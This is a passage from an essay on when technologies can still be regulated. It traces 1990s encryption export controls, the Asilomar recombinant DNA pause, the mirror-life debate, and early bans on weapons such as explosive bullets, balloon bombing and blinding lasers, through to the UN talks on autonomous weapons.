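Other officials thought the moment had passed. The NSA wanted to keep good encryption from spreading overseas, but a Defense Department memorandum written two weeks after the announcement contains the comment "Actually, it is too late." Someone had searched the internet for DES code and found it in three minutes and fourteen seconds. Gilmore (1993), in *Some FOIA results re Clipper*, published this memorandum and another, dated three days later and addressed to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The later one omits the "too late" remark and adds that "widespread availability has not led to widespread use".

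Both observations were correct, but they concern different windows. The government could no longer stop determined foreigners from getting DES, because anyone with a modem could download it. Most people were still not using it, so the government might still influence what they would use by default.

Clipper did not achieve this. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part of the system that gave the government access while keeping the encryption. Few private customers wanted the chip. Clipper also did nothing about free software, which the agencies had identified as a problem before they launched the chip. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* quotes William Perry, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, admitting in October 1993 that the government could not control computers on sale in ordinary shops.

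The administration then tried to use export rules to encourage key recovery. From the end of 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength if it included a way to recover the keys. Companies that promised to develop such products could also export 56-bit encryption without key recovery for two years. The policy depended on foreign customers wanting key recovery and foreign governments supporting it. EPIC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), an international survey, found few domestic controls on encryption abroad and little support for giving keys to a third party.

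### Foreign availability

Companies that wanted the export rules relaxed questioned the point of stopping an American from selling something that a German would sell instead. They were applying the test of foreign availability, under which an export control stops working once the people it is meant to deprive can buy an equivalent elsewhere.

The test also existed in law, but its form depended on which list covered a product. For ordinary goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department had to consider whether foreigners could already get something substantially equivalent, while the State Department could ignore this for munitions. Classifying encryption as a munition therefore let the government keep a control without having to show that it still worked.

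The law did not require officials to count foreign encryption products, so opponents of the export controls counted them. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began a survey in April 1993. By March 1996 it had found 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones. The December 1997 edition of the survey listed 656 foreign products from 29 countries.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the survey at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They asked specialist mailing lists for information, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 foreign products from 35 countries, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition against the controls, paid for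 part of the work.

Counting products exaggerates how far a control has failed. The National Research Council noted that Trusted Information Systems had brochures for every product it counted but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. The council's committee read some of the brochures and found serious flaws in the products they described. One British program accepted single-character keys, and an Israeli one let users set the minimum key length to zero. The committee added that comparable American products were probably no better.

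More importantly, most of the products did nothing except encrypt. People seldom buy a separate program to protect their files, but they will use encryption if it comes with their email or spreadsheet. In January 1996, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Critics could therefore correctly list hundreds of foreign products even though the government found none of the kind that mattered most to it.

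The National Research Council observed that officials asked what foreigners could already buy, whereas companies asked what a competitor might be selling by the time their own product was ready. The companies' question was the better one for judging whether a window was closing. By 1998 the companies could point to Brokat, a German firm that had barely existed four years earlier. According to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, Brokat won half of the European internet banking market because it could offer stronger encryption than German banks could get from Netscape or Microsoft.

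### The findings of 1996

Congress had asked the National Research Council for an independent review. Thirteen of the sixteen members of its committee held security clearances, and they concluded that the secret material was not essential to the debate. This weakened a common defence of the controls, that critics would change their minds if they knew what officials knew.

The committee found that the controls had done some of what their supporters claimed. American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology, foreign firms had not filled the gap left by missing American products, and much intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. But encryption was also rare inside the United States, where no law restricted it. The committee thought that both the controls and a lack of interest explained its low use abroad, but it could not tell how much each contributed.

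Export controls also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Selling two versions of a program was expensive, so companies often sold everyone the weak one. Netscape sold Americans a strong version of its browser in shops and offered a weaker version, with 40-bit keys, to anyone online. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version because it was easier to get.

The committee also argued that government policy on software that companies build their systems around matters only "during a small window of time", because such software is expensive to replace once it is in place. Both sides could use this argument from entrenchment. Supporters of government access could argue for getting it quickly into the first products that companies adopted, while opponents of the controls could argue for lifting them before companies adopted foreign products instead.

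The committee concluded that widespread use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run", because controls can slow the spread of products but cannot contain knowledge. It recommended that the government relax the controls step by step, starting with DES, but not abolish them.

### The end of most controls

At the end of 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, but it exempted encryption from the usual rule on foreign availability. Pressure to relax the controls continued in the courts and in Congress. A federal judge had ruled in April 1996 that a program's source code counted as speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals court reached a similar view in May 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes 1999 bills to relax the rules, some of which passed their committees but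 went no further.

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

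The change had several causes. George Washington University's web page for its *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says that the survey "arguably" contributed, which seems about right. Hoffman's team presented it to Congress only three months before the announcement, when courts, legislators and a booming internet industry were all pushing policy in the same direction.

### What had closed

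By 1993, the government had in practice lost control over who could obtain strong encryption software, as the Defense Department admitted in a memorandum that year. The government recognised this in its rules of 2000. It had lost control because the software had spread, which no later law could reverse.

But the government could still put pressure on the companies whose products most people use, which is why demands for access continued after the controls ended. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) updated the survey of 1999 at a time when American officials were again asking for access. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but the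 press reported a new one in the autumn, limited to British users. In the European Union, governments argued for years over whether to make messaging services scan private messages for images of child abuse. In November 2025 they agreed on a position without compulsory scanning, and negotiations with the European Parliament continued into 2026.

Such a law could still affect hundreds of millions of people, because a few companies supply most of their phones and messaging apps. It would do much less about criminals willing to install something else, as opponents of Clipper argued in 1993. Whether the window for compulsory access is still open therefore depends on whether the law is meant to reach most users or those criminals.

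Officials in 1993 were right that strong encryption would reach ordinary people, but they expected it much too soon. Smartphones and the largest messaging services made it standard only in the 2010s. The AT&T device, which had alarmed the officials, was a poor indicator of the timing.

### Failure or delay?

On one reading, the export controls failed. Major powers used their own codes, which American export law could not restrict, and other determined users could download what they needed. American companies lost an unknown number of sales, and the National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of a hundred.

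On the other reading, the controls worked as intended and delayed the adoption of encryption by default. Vermeer thinks they very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But there is little evidence of a long delay. Demand was low before the controls became controversial and stayed low after they ended. In 2017, seventeen years after the new rules, only about half of web traffic in common browsers was encrypted. The controls may have added some years to a process that would have been slow anyway. The value of what the NSA intercepted in those years is still secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

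The harm to security is easier to document. To satisfy the old rules, engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into the standards for secure web connections, and many servers kept them long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these options. In FREAK, an attacker on the network tricked a browser and a server into using a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the 1992 export rules allowed. By 2015 anyone could break such a key within hours for about $100 of rented computing. Vermeer reports that in 2023 researchers found a similar weakness in a radio standard used by emergency services.

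Vermeer calls the episode "a cautionary tale" for AI governance. He argues that governments find it much harder to control knowledge and software than physical goods, a distinction that also matters for American export controls on AI chips. He also blames the collapse of Inman's agreement with academics, because the government stopped consulting the people whose work it was restricting. This explains the bitterness of the 1990s better than it explains the outcome, since goodwill would not have made software harder to copy. For AI that is widely accessible but could be very dangerous, Vermeer suggests looking to the history of genetic engineering instead.

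## Recombinant DNA in 1975 and mirror life today

The history of genetic engineering that Vermeer recommends begins in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked Berg what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people. He could not rule out that they would spread cancer, so he put the experiment off.

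By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy the product, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed, and nobody knew whether it was dangerous.

### The pause and the rules

In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

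The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out how to resume. They had almost no data on the hazards, so they ranked experiments by a rough guess at their risk and matched the containment to the rank. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weaker bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait.

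The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four grades of laboratory, from ordinary ones to sealed facilities of the kind used for lethal viruses, and three grades of bacteria. In the middle grade of bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants.

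Evidence soon suggested that the rules were too strict. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to start an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that year that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium was unlikely to start making an animal protein by accident. NIH scientists then tested the original fear by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less likely to cause infection than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

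### Why biologists could act so early

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and the people who ran them mostly knew each other. One agency paid for most of the American research, so it could enforce rules without a new law. No company yet sold anything made with recombinant DNA. The pause also required little sacrifice, because it covered only some experiments and the scientists expected to resume them. Such a pause comes close to Collingridge's advice to prefer policies that are easy to correct.

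These conditions did not last. Boyer co-founded Genentech two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, and in September 1978 the company announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria. Genentech used artificial genes, which the rules treated more leniently than human DNA. A Harvard team that wanted to use the human gene had to fly to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to find a secure enough laboratory. By then a delay could mean losing a valuable race, and another voluntary pause would have been much harder to arrange. The government could still have regulated the industry, so only the window for a few scientists to stop by mutual agreement had closed.

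James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it as a false alarm. The risks did prove much smaller than the signers had feared, but they could not have known this in 1974, and seven months was not long to wait to find out more. Because the rules never had to contain anything very dangerous, Asilomar is weak evidence that early rules prevent disasters, though it does show that scientists can impose such rules on themselves.

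The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that the meeting could agree on laboratory safety in a few days. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar and had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it was also setting up a secret programme to make such weapons with the new methods. Rules about sealed laboratories in universities did not affect that programme.

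Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. The scientists' fear of outsiders looks exaggerated. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about half a year while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel recommended allowing the work under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

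### What mirror life is

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each, building DNA from right-handed sugars and proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

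In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal Science against trying to make mirror bacteria, which they argued could infect a wide range of animals and plants (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps to trigger antibodies, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria leak through the skin and gut all the time, and the immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, without needing any special adaptation to it.

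Predators might not stop them either, including phages, the viruses that kill many bacteria in nature. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38, says he is certain that mirror bacteria would resist phages. Adamala and colleagues write that most natural antibiotics might fail too. They considered engineering the bacteria to depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but concluded that evolution or human error could undo this safeguard, and that anyone who had such a bacterium could remove it fairly easily.

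Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive well. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he said they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept this handicap, but reply that *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, that such nutrients are common, and that freedom from predators might make up for slower feeding. Ellington's objection seems stronger for soil and water, where mirror bacteria would have to compete with natural ones, than for the inside of an animal's body, where they would normally have few competitors.

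Whether mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is also less settled than the warnings imply. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but that the evidence for immune evasion is weaker. Some researchers point out that the sugar chains on cell surfaces, which immune systems use to distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones, already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants scientists to test the immune response. They can do this with mirror molecules, without making anything alive. The NIH tested its fears about recombinant DNA in a similar way in the 1970s, but it could give the actual bacteria to mice, and nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a mirror bacterium.

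### How far off it is

Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments. The usual estimate of ten to thirty years comes from the accompanying technical report. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the report also warned that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

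WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes a "window of opportunity" because it says the capability is at least a decade away. It repeats the Science article's estimate in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent support. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might achieve the capability sooner. A government or a very rich person could afford this. Relman also signed the Science article.

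The warning was overdue. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop, Smith lists earlier warnings from 1992 and 2010, neither of which stopped the research. Ireland writes that as late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

Kate Adamala, first author of the Science article, had worked on mirror cells. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she admits that she missed the early warning signs even though she also worked on biosafety. She was solving one part of the problem and was not equipped to think about ecology or medicine. She thinks scientists were lucky to catch the danger in time. The warning is more credible because several of the scientists who issued it gave up their own long-term goal to do so.

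### What has happened since the warning

Adamala and colleagues proposed that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders not support such attempts. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They would not restrict other work on mirror molecules, since some of these molecules could become long-lasting drugs.

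Much of the response has been supportive:

- In February 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows it to be safe.
- Germany's biological safety commission reviewed the warning that September and supported its main findings.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025.
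- Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy, have ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror organisms. Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse.
- In February 2026 an American and a Chinese policy organisation jointly called for national and international safeguards.
- In 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define "red lines".

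None of these statements, guidance documents or voluntary policies binds a laboratory that has its own money. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not even declared a moratorium on work aimed directly at mirror life. The lack of a moratorium may matter less than it seems, because nobody is known to be doing this work.

Mirror life shares some of the conditions that helped in 1974. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and chemists can make mirror molecules without them, so little would be lost by not creating them. But no single funder dominates, and the restraint has no planned end, whereas Berg's colleagues only had to wait for better containment.

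Researchers disagree more about the steps that lead towards mirror life. Some think any new limits are premature. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says that scientists are nowhere near making a mirror bacterium and that much of the concern is speculative. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made many of the most advanced mirror molecules, has argued for guidelines on all synthetic organisms, mirror-image or not.

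A RAND scientist argues in Issues in Science and Technology for much broader restrictions on research. He writes that people who want to cause a catastrophe can't do the expensive groundwork themselves, so legitimate researchers should stop early enough that nobody else can finish the work. He accepts that this may sacrifice useful research. His argument is good if a mirror bacterium would be as deadly as the 38 scientists fear, so Fady's proposed experiments are valuable to both sides.

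### The steps to watch

To build a mirror bacterium, scientists would probably combine work on making larger mirror molecules with efforts to assemble an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. Once someone can assemble an ordinary cell, they could in principle repeat the process with mirror parts. The table lists the main steps, using the smallest genome scientists have built for a working cell as a guide to what a mirror cell would need.

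| Step | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enzymes that copy mirror DNA and RNA | Achieved, starting in 2016 |
| Mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins | Chemists have made some of its parts but not a working ribosome |
| Mirror genome | Strands of a few thousand units, against the roughly 530,000 needed |
| Full set of mirror proteins | Individual large proteins, against the more than 400 kinds needed |
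| Ordinary cell built from non-living parts | Not achieved |

Building a mirror ribosome is the most disputed step. A working one would let scientists produce mirror proteins in bulk instead of assembling each one chemically. WHO notes that some scientists consider it a red line. Others want one for making drugs in a test tube, which Fady could accept if nobody ever put the ribosome into a cell. But the ribosome would remove one of the hardest obstacles to creating mirror life for anyone who ignored that condition.

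This list is less useful than the list of remaining missile tests was in 1969. Nobody knows how long each step will take. The last row is also a respectable goal that many laboratories are openly pursuing, and the Science article does not propose to restrict it. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that these laboratories had not succeeded by July 2026. If one does, the remaining time could shrink suddenly, even if nobody has worked on mirror life.

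*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there are "few reliable early warning signs". It therefore rejects watching the science and tightening the rules as the danger approaches, and urges governments to start now on treaties and laws, which take years. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe asks for less. She told Ireland that many of the people involved feel it is too early to act, and asked what signs they base this on. She wants them to agree on the signs in advance and make someone responsible for watching for them. The two proposals are compatible, and hers would cost almost nothing.

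Scientists are also looking for ways to detect mirror organisms themselves. Participants at a US workshop raised the question, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that a method may now exist. Finding mirror bacteria in a river would show that someone had already made them, just as the radioactive dust of 1949 showed that the Soviet Union had already tested an atomic bomb. A detector might be more useful in laboratories, where inspectors could use it to check compliance with a ban.

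## Weapons regulated before they were used

A ban on mirror bacteria would cover something nobody has made, and governments have occasionally tried to do the same with weapons. In a 2025 study in *International Affairs*, researchers looked for weapons that states had tried to control by law before the weapons existed or armies had used them much. They found surprisingly few, and examined three cases from different periods with different reputations for success: the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

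They conclude that early rules are worth making even when they fail, because later negotiators can build on them. Three cases can show how this happens, but not how often. In all three, states also adopted a rule, at least for a while. Including attempts that produced no rule, such as the Baruch Plan and the proposals to ban MIRVs, would make early control look less promising.

### Usefulness and shock

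The study explains what happened to each rule mainly by how useful governments expect the weapon to be and by moral objection to it. Campaigners usually strengthen that objection through shock, the public outrage at what a weapon does to its victims.

Campaigners who want to ban a weapon before it is used have no victims to point to. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan opposed a ban on shells filled with poison gas, arguing that nobody could show they were cruel because nobody had developed them yet. Campaigners in this position often compare the new weapon to one that people already find abhorrent.

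Governments also have to guess how useful a new weapon will be, and they often guess wrong. Even a government that expects a weapon to be useful may support a ban out of self-interest if it expects its rivals to gain more from the weapon.

### Explosive bullets

The first explosive bullets of the 1860s went off only against hard surfaces, and their makers intended them for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer type also exploded on contact with softer targets, including people. The Russian government offered to give these bullets up if others did the same. In St Petersburg in 1868, nineteen states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Russia may have been thinking of its heavy losses in the Crimean War, or may have wanted to stop other armies from adopting the bullet.

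Britain made sure that the 1868 declaration banned exploding bullets only in wars between the signatories, which left it free to use them in its empire. In the 1890s, at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, it began making a bullet that expanded inside the body instead of exploding. The declaration did not cover this "dum-dum" bullet, but critics in Parliament complained that it violated the declaration's spirit, and ministers struggled to answer them.

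The Hague conference banned expanding bullets in 1899. The head of the relevant commission pointed out that the proposed wording resembled what Britain had approved in 1868. Many delegations also favored the ban because they thought it would mainly hurt Britain. By 1907 Britain had accepted it to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet. An article from the Hoover Institution calls the ban a precedent, "but fragile without enforcement".

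The study describes the original 1868 ban as mostly unchallenged, which seems too generous. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, notes that small explosive munitions have become commonplace, including rounds for heavy machine guns and 20-millimetre cannon. A 20-millimetre shell weighs about 100 grams, well under the 400 grams below which the 1868 ban prohibited explosive projectiles. The surviving rule is narrower and mainly concerns bullets designed to explode inside a person.

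### Bombing from the air

In 1899 the only way to bomb from the air was to drop something from a balloon, with very poor aim. The delegates at The Hague banned this for five years, but Britain refused to join. The ban was short because the delegates expected somebody to build a more accurate, steerable airship soon.

The time limit made the ban easy to correct, as Collingridge would have advised, but supporters had to win agreement again when it expired. When they tried in 1907, aircraft looked far more promising. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewal, and a lawyer writing in 1910 thought this was mainly because each had made progress in aviation. Britain now supported the ban because it feared that aircraft would threaten its navy. Too few states ratified the renewed ban for it to have much effect. The conference also added the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against bombarding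 undefended towns.

The first successful bombing from an aeroplane came in November 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Lawyers drafted new rules in 1923, but governments never adopted them. In the early 1930s the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but the plan failed, partly because civil aircraft could do some of the same work. States did not agree on a treaty with detailed rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

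If there was a window for banning air attack altogether, it had closed by 1907. The delegates of 1899 correctly predicted that the technology would improve, but they treated this as a reason to let the ban expire.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Sweden tried again with Switzerland in 1986, at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Most governments knew little about the weapons and regarded them as science fiction.

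Campaigners for a ban on blinding laser weapons had almost no victims to point to. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker through his rangefinder and was instantly blinded in one eye. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims, so the later ban came after some use of the weapons.

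In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet called *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, which linked laser weapons to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Other opponents of blinding lasers noted that no country still blinded people as a punishment, though many still had the death penalty.

In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two types of laser that could be used against people, and Human Rights Watch obtained a fact sheet for a Chinese one. The United States had been a leading opponent of a ban, but in September its Secretary of Defense, William Perry, announced that blinding was unacceptable as a method of warfare. On 13 October, states meeting in Vienna adopted the ban as a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Doswald-Beck 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*).

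ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), an article on the Red Cross's blog, argues that the best chance for an early ban comes in a "viability window", when a battle-ready weapon seems imminent but nobody has used it in battle. Before this window opens, most governments do not take the problem seriously. Lasers fit this pattern well, since 22 years of proposals achieved little and the ban followed within months of the advertisements.

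As aircraft became viable between 1899 and 1907, governments became less willing to ban bombing from the air. When a weapon is nearly ready, both its uses and its dangers become clearer, and a ban is likely only if the dangers impress governments more.

### Did anyone want these weapons?

The laser ban has lasted, and 110 states had ratified it by July 2024. But it may have lasted because few armies cared about the weapon. If governments only agree to ban weapons they would have done without, early bans will look successful while preventing very little. This selection problem is the main reason to doubt that the success with lasers would carry over to other technologies.

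SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the military usefulness of blinding lasers as limited. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that countries had worked on tactical lasers for at least twenty years, but it believed that none had begun full-scale production. The protocol on blinding lasers was also narrow. The Red Cross wanted to prohibit all blinding as a method of warfare, but the protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies could keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distances.

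However, the United States had shown some interest in laser weapons. Human Rights Watch found that the country had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War without using them, and that its laboratories were working on at least six others. Its military lawyers had concluded that deliberate blinding was legal. The campaign therefore probably changed the outcome of a fairly close decision, but this is weak evidence that campaigns can restrict weapons that armies badly want.

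States can also be wrong about what they will want later. The Hague conference banned gas shells in 1899, over Mahan's objection, when most delegations presumed gas was not essential. Armies then fired gas shells by the million in the First World War. Dum-dum bullets are the best counterexample to the view that states give up only weapons they consider inessential. Britain gave them up even though it was already using them and thought them effective.

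To separate the effect of timing from that of usefulness, researchers would need to include more weapons, record how much each army wanted them and count the campaigns that produced no rule. The political scientist Neil Renic described part of such a comparison in a seminar at Oxford University. It covers six cases, including rules made while a weapon was spreading and rules made after long use.

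### Do failed rules help later ones?

The study argues that even failed attempts to regulate bombing were useful. When France bombed German factories in 1915, it evidently felt a need to justify the raid, saying that the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules, which were never adopted, when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1963 a court in Tokyo treated the same rules as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

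If a successful rule counts in favour of acting early, and a failed one counts as groundwork for later success, no result could count against acting early. The researchers want to judge rules over the long term but do not say how long that is. Seventy-eight years passed between the first ban on bombing from balloons and the treaty of 1977. The destruction of cities in the Second World War explains that treaty at least as well as the balloon ban does.

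The claim is easier to test if it is narrowed to whether later negotiators used the earlier rule. In the case of dum-dum bullets, they did so on the record within 31 years. The evidence on bombing is weaker, because people cited the old rules for decades while air forces kept breaking them.

States also agreed on rules for landmines and incendiary weapons, but only after armies had used both for decades. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reports that by July 2024, 106 states had ratified the protocol on mines and 116 the one on incendiary weapons, similar to the 110 for the one on lasers. Starting early was evidently not necessary to reach an agreement, though ratifications are weak evidence of how well states comply.

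The wording of an early rule may matter more than its date. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) asked 450 professionals in national security law to write opinions on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. He varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was, and whether the government asking for advice had a strong interest in being allowed to use it. General wording made the lawyers more likely to agree that the old rule applied, even when the technology was unprecedented and interests diverged.

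Canfil uses "general" to mean broad, as in a category covering all poisonous gases, rather than vague. Vague wording tends to cause arguments. He contrasts two treaties on chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has about 350 words, and for five decades governments stretched it to cover new chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has more than 200 pages but needed a formal amendment to cover the novichok nerve agents.

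The declaration of 1868 contained both precise and broad wording. Its ban on light explosive projectiles did not cover the dum-dum bullet, but its preamble condemned unnecessary suffering, which helped critics argue that the bullet was wrong. So an early rule that fails may still be useful if it states a principle broad enough to cover the next weapon. Canfil's experiment supports this only indirectly, because governments can ignore legal advice and the experiment tested only how lawyers argue.

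### Autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons is a current test of these ideas. At UN talks in 2019, Brazil spoke of a "narrow historical window of opportunity" and Chile urged the other delegates to act that day. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later set a deadline of 2026. Austria's ambassador, in Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), took this to mean a binding agreement by that year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a deadline for starting negotiations. States neither concluded a binding agreement nor started negotiations by the deadline.

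Most governments say they want some action on autonomous weapons. In the UN General Assembly, 152 states voted for a resolution on them in 2023 and 166 in 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 supporters in an October 2026 committee vote. These resolutions are not binding, and supporting one is easier than supporting a treaty. At the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November, the same campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

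The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night of talks. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still required states to "negotiate" an agreement that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, both phrases had been removed and states would only "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but JURIST also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

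Government experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty.

Meanwhile, armies have begun using the weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing deployment in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars, but it is mainly about drones, many of which a person still steers. ABC News reports activists' narrower claim that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have appeared in a few places but are not yet widespread. It is too late to ban these weapons before anyone uses them, but states could still agree on limits before the weapons become common.

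The convention's consensus rule cannot fully explain the failure to regulate autonomous weapons, because the laser ban passed under the same rule. The difference in 1995 was that the United States changed its mind. Governments expect much more from autonomous weapons than they did from blinding lasers, and the Red Cross blog noted in 2019 that a person shot by an autonomous weapon suffers the same wound as anyone else who is shot. Supporters argue that the weapons could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. It is therefore harder to shock people about autonomous weapons than it was about blinding lasers, even now that there may be victims.

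The blog's forecast about the viability window was half right. As the weapons became real, many uncommitted governments moved towards a treaty, but the United States and Russia did not. The blog had predicted that some states would hold out, and that a ban without those two would still stigmatise the weapons.

Løvold thinks the willing states will now have to work outside the convention. States did this with landmines in 1997 and produced a treaty that most of the world joined. But in 2025 five European countries, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving that treaty because they wanted mines for defence against Russia. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to win over the same countries while those countries are seeing what the weapons can do in Ukraine.

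## Dated warnings about AI law, 2023 to 2026

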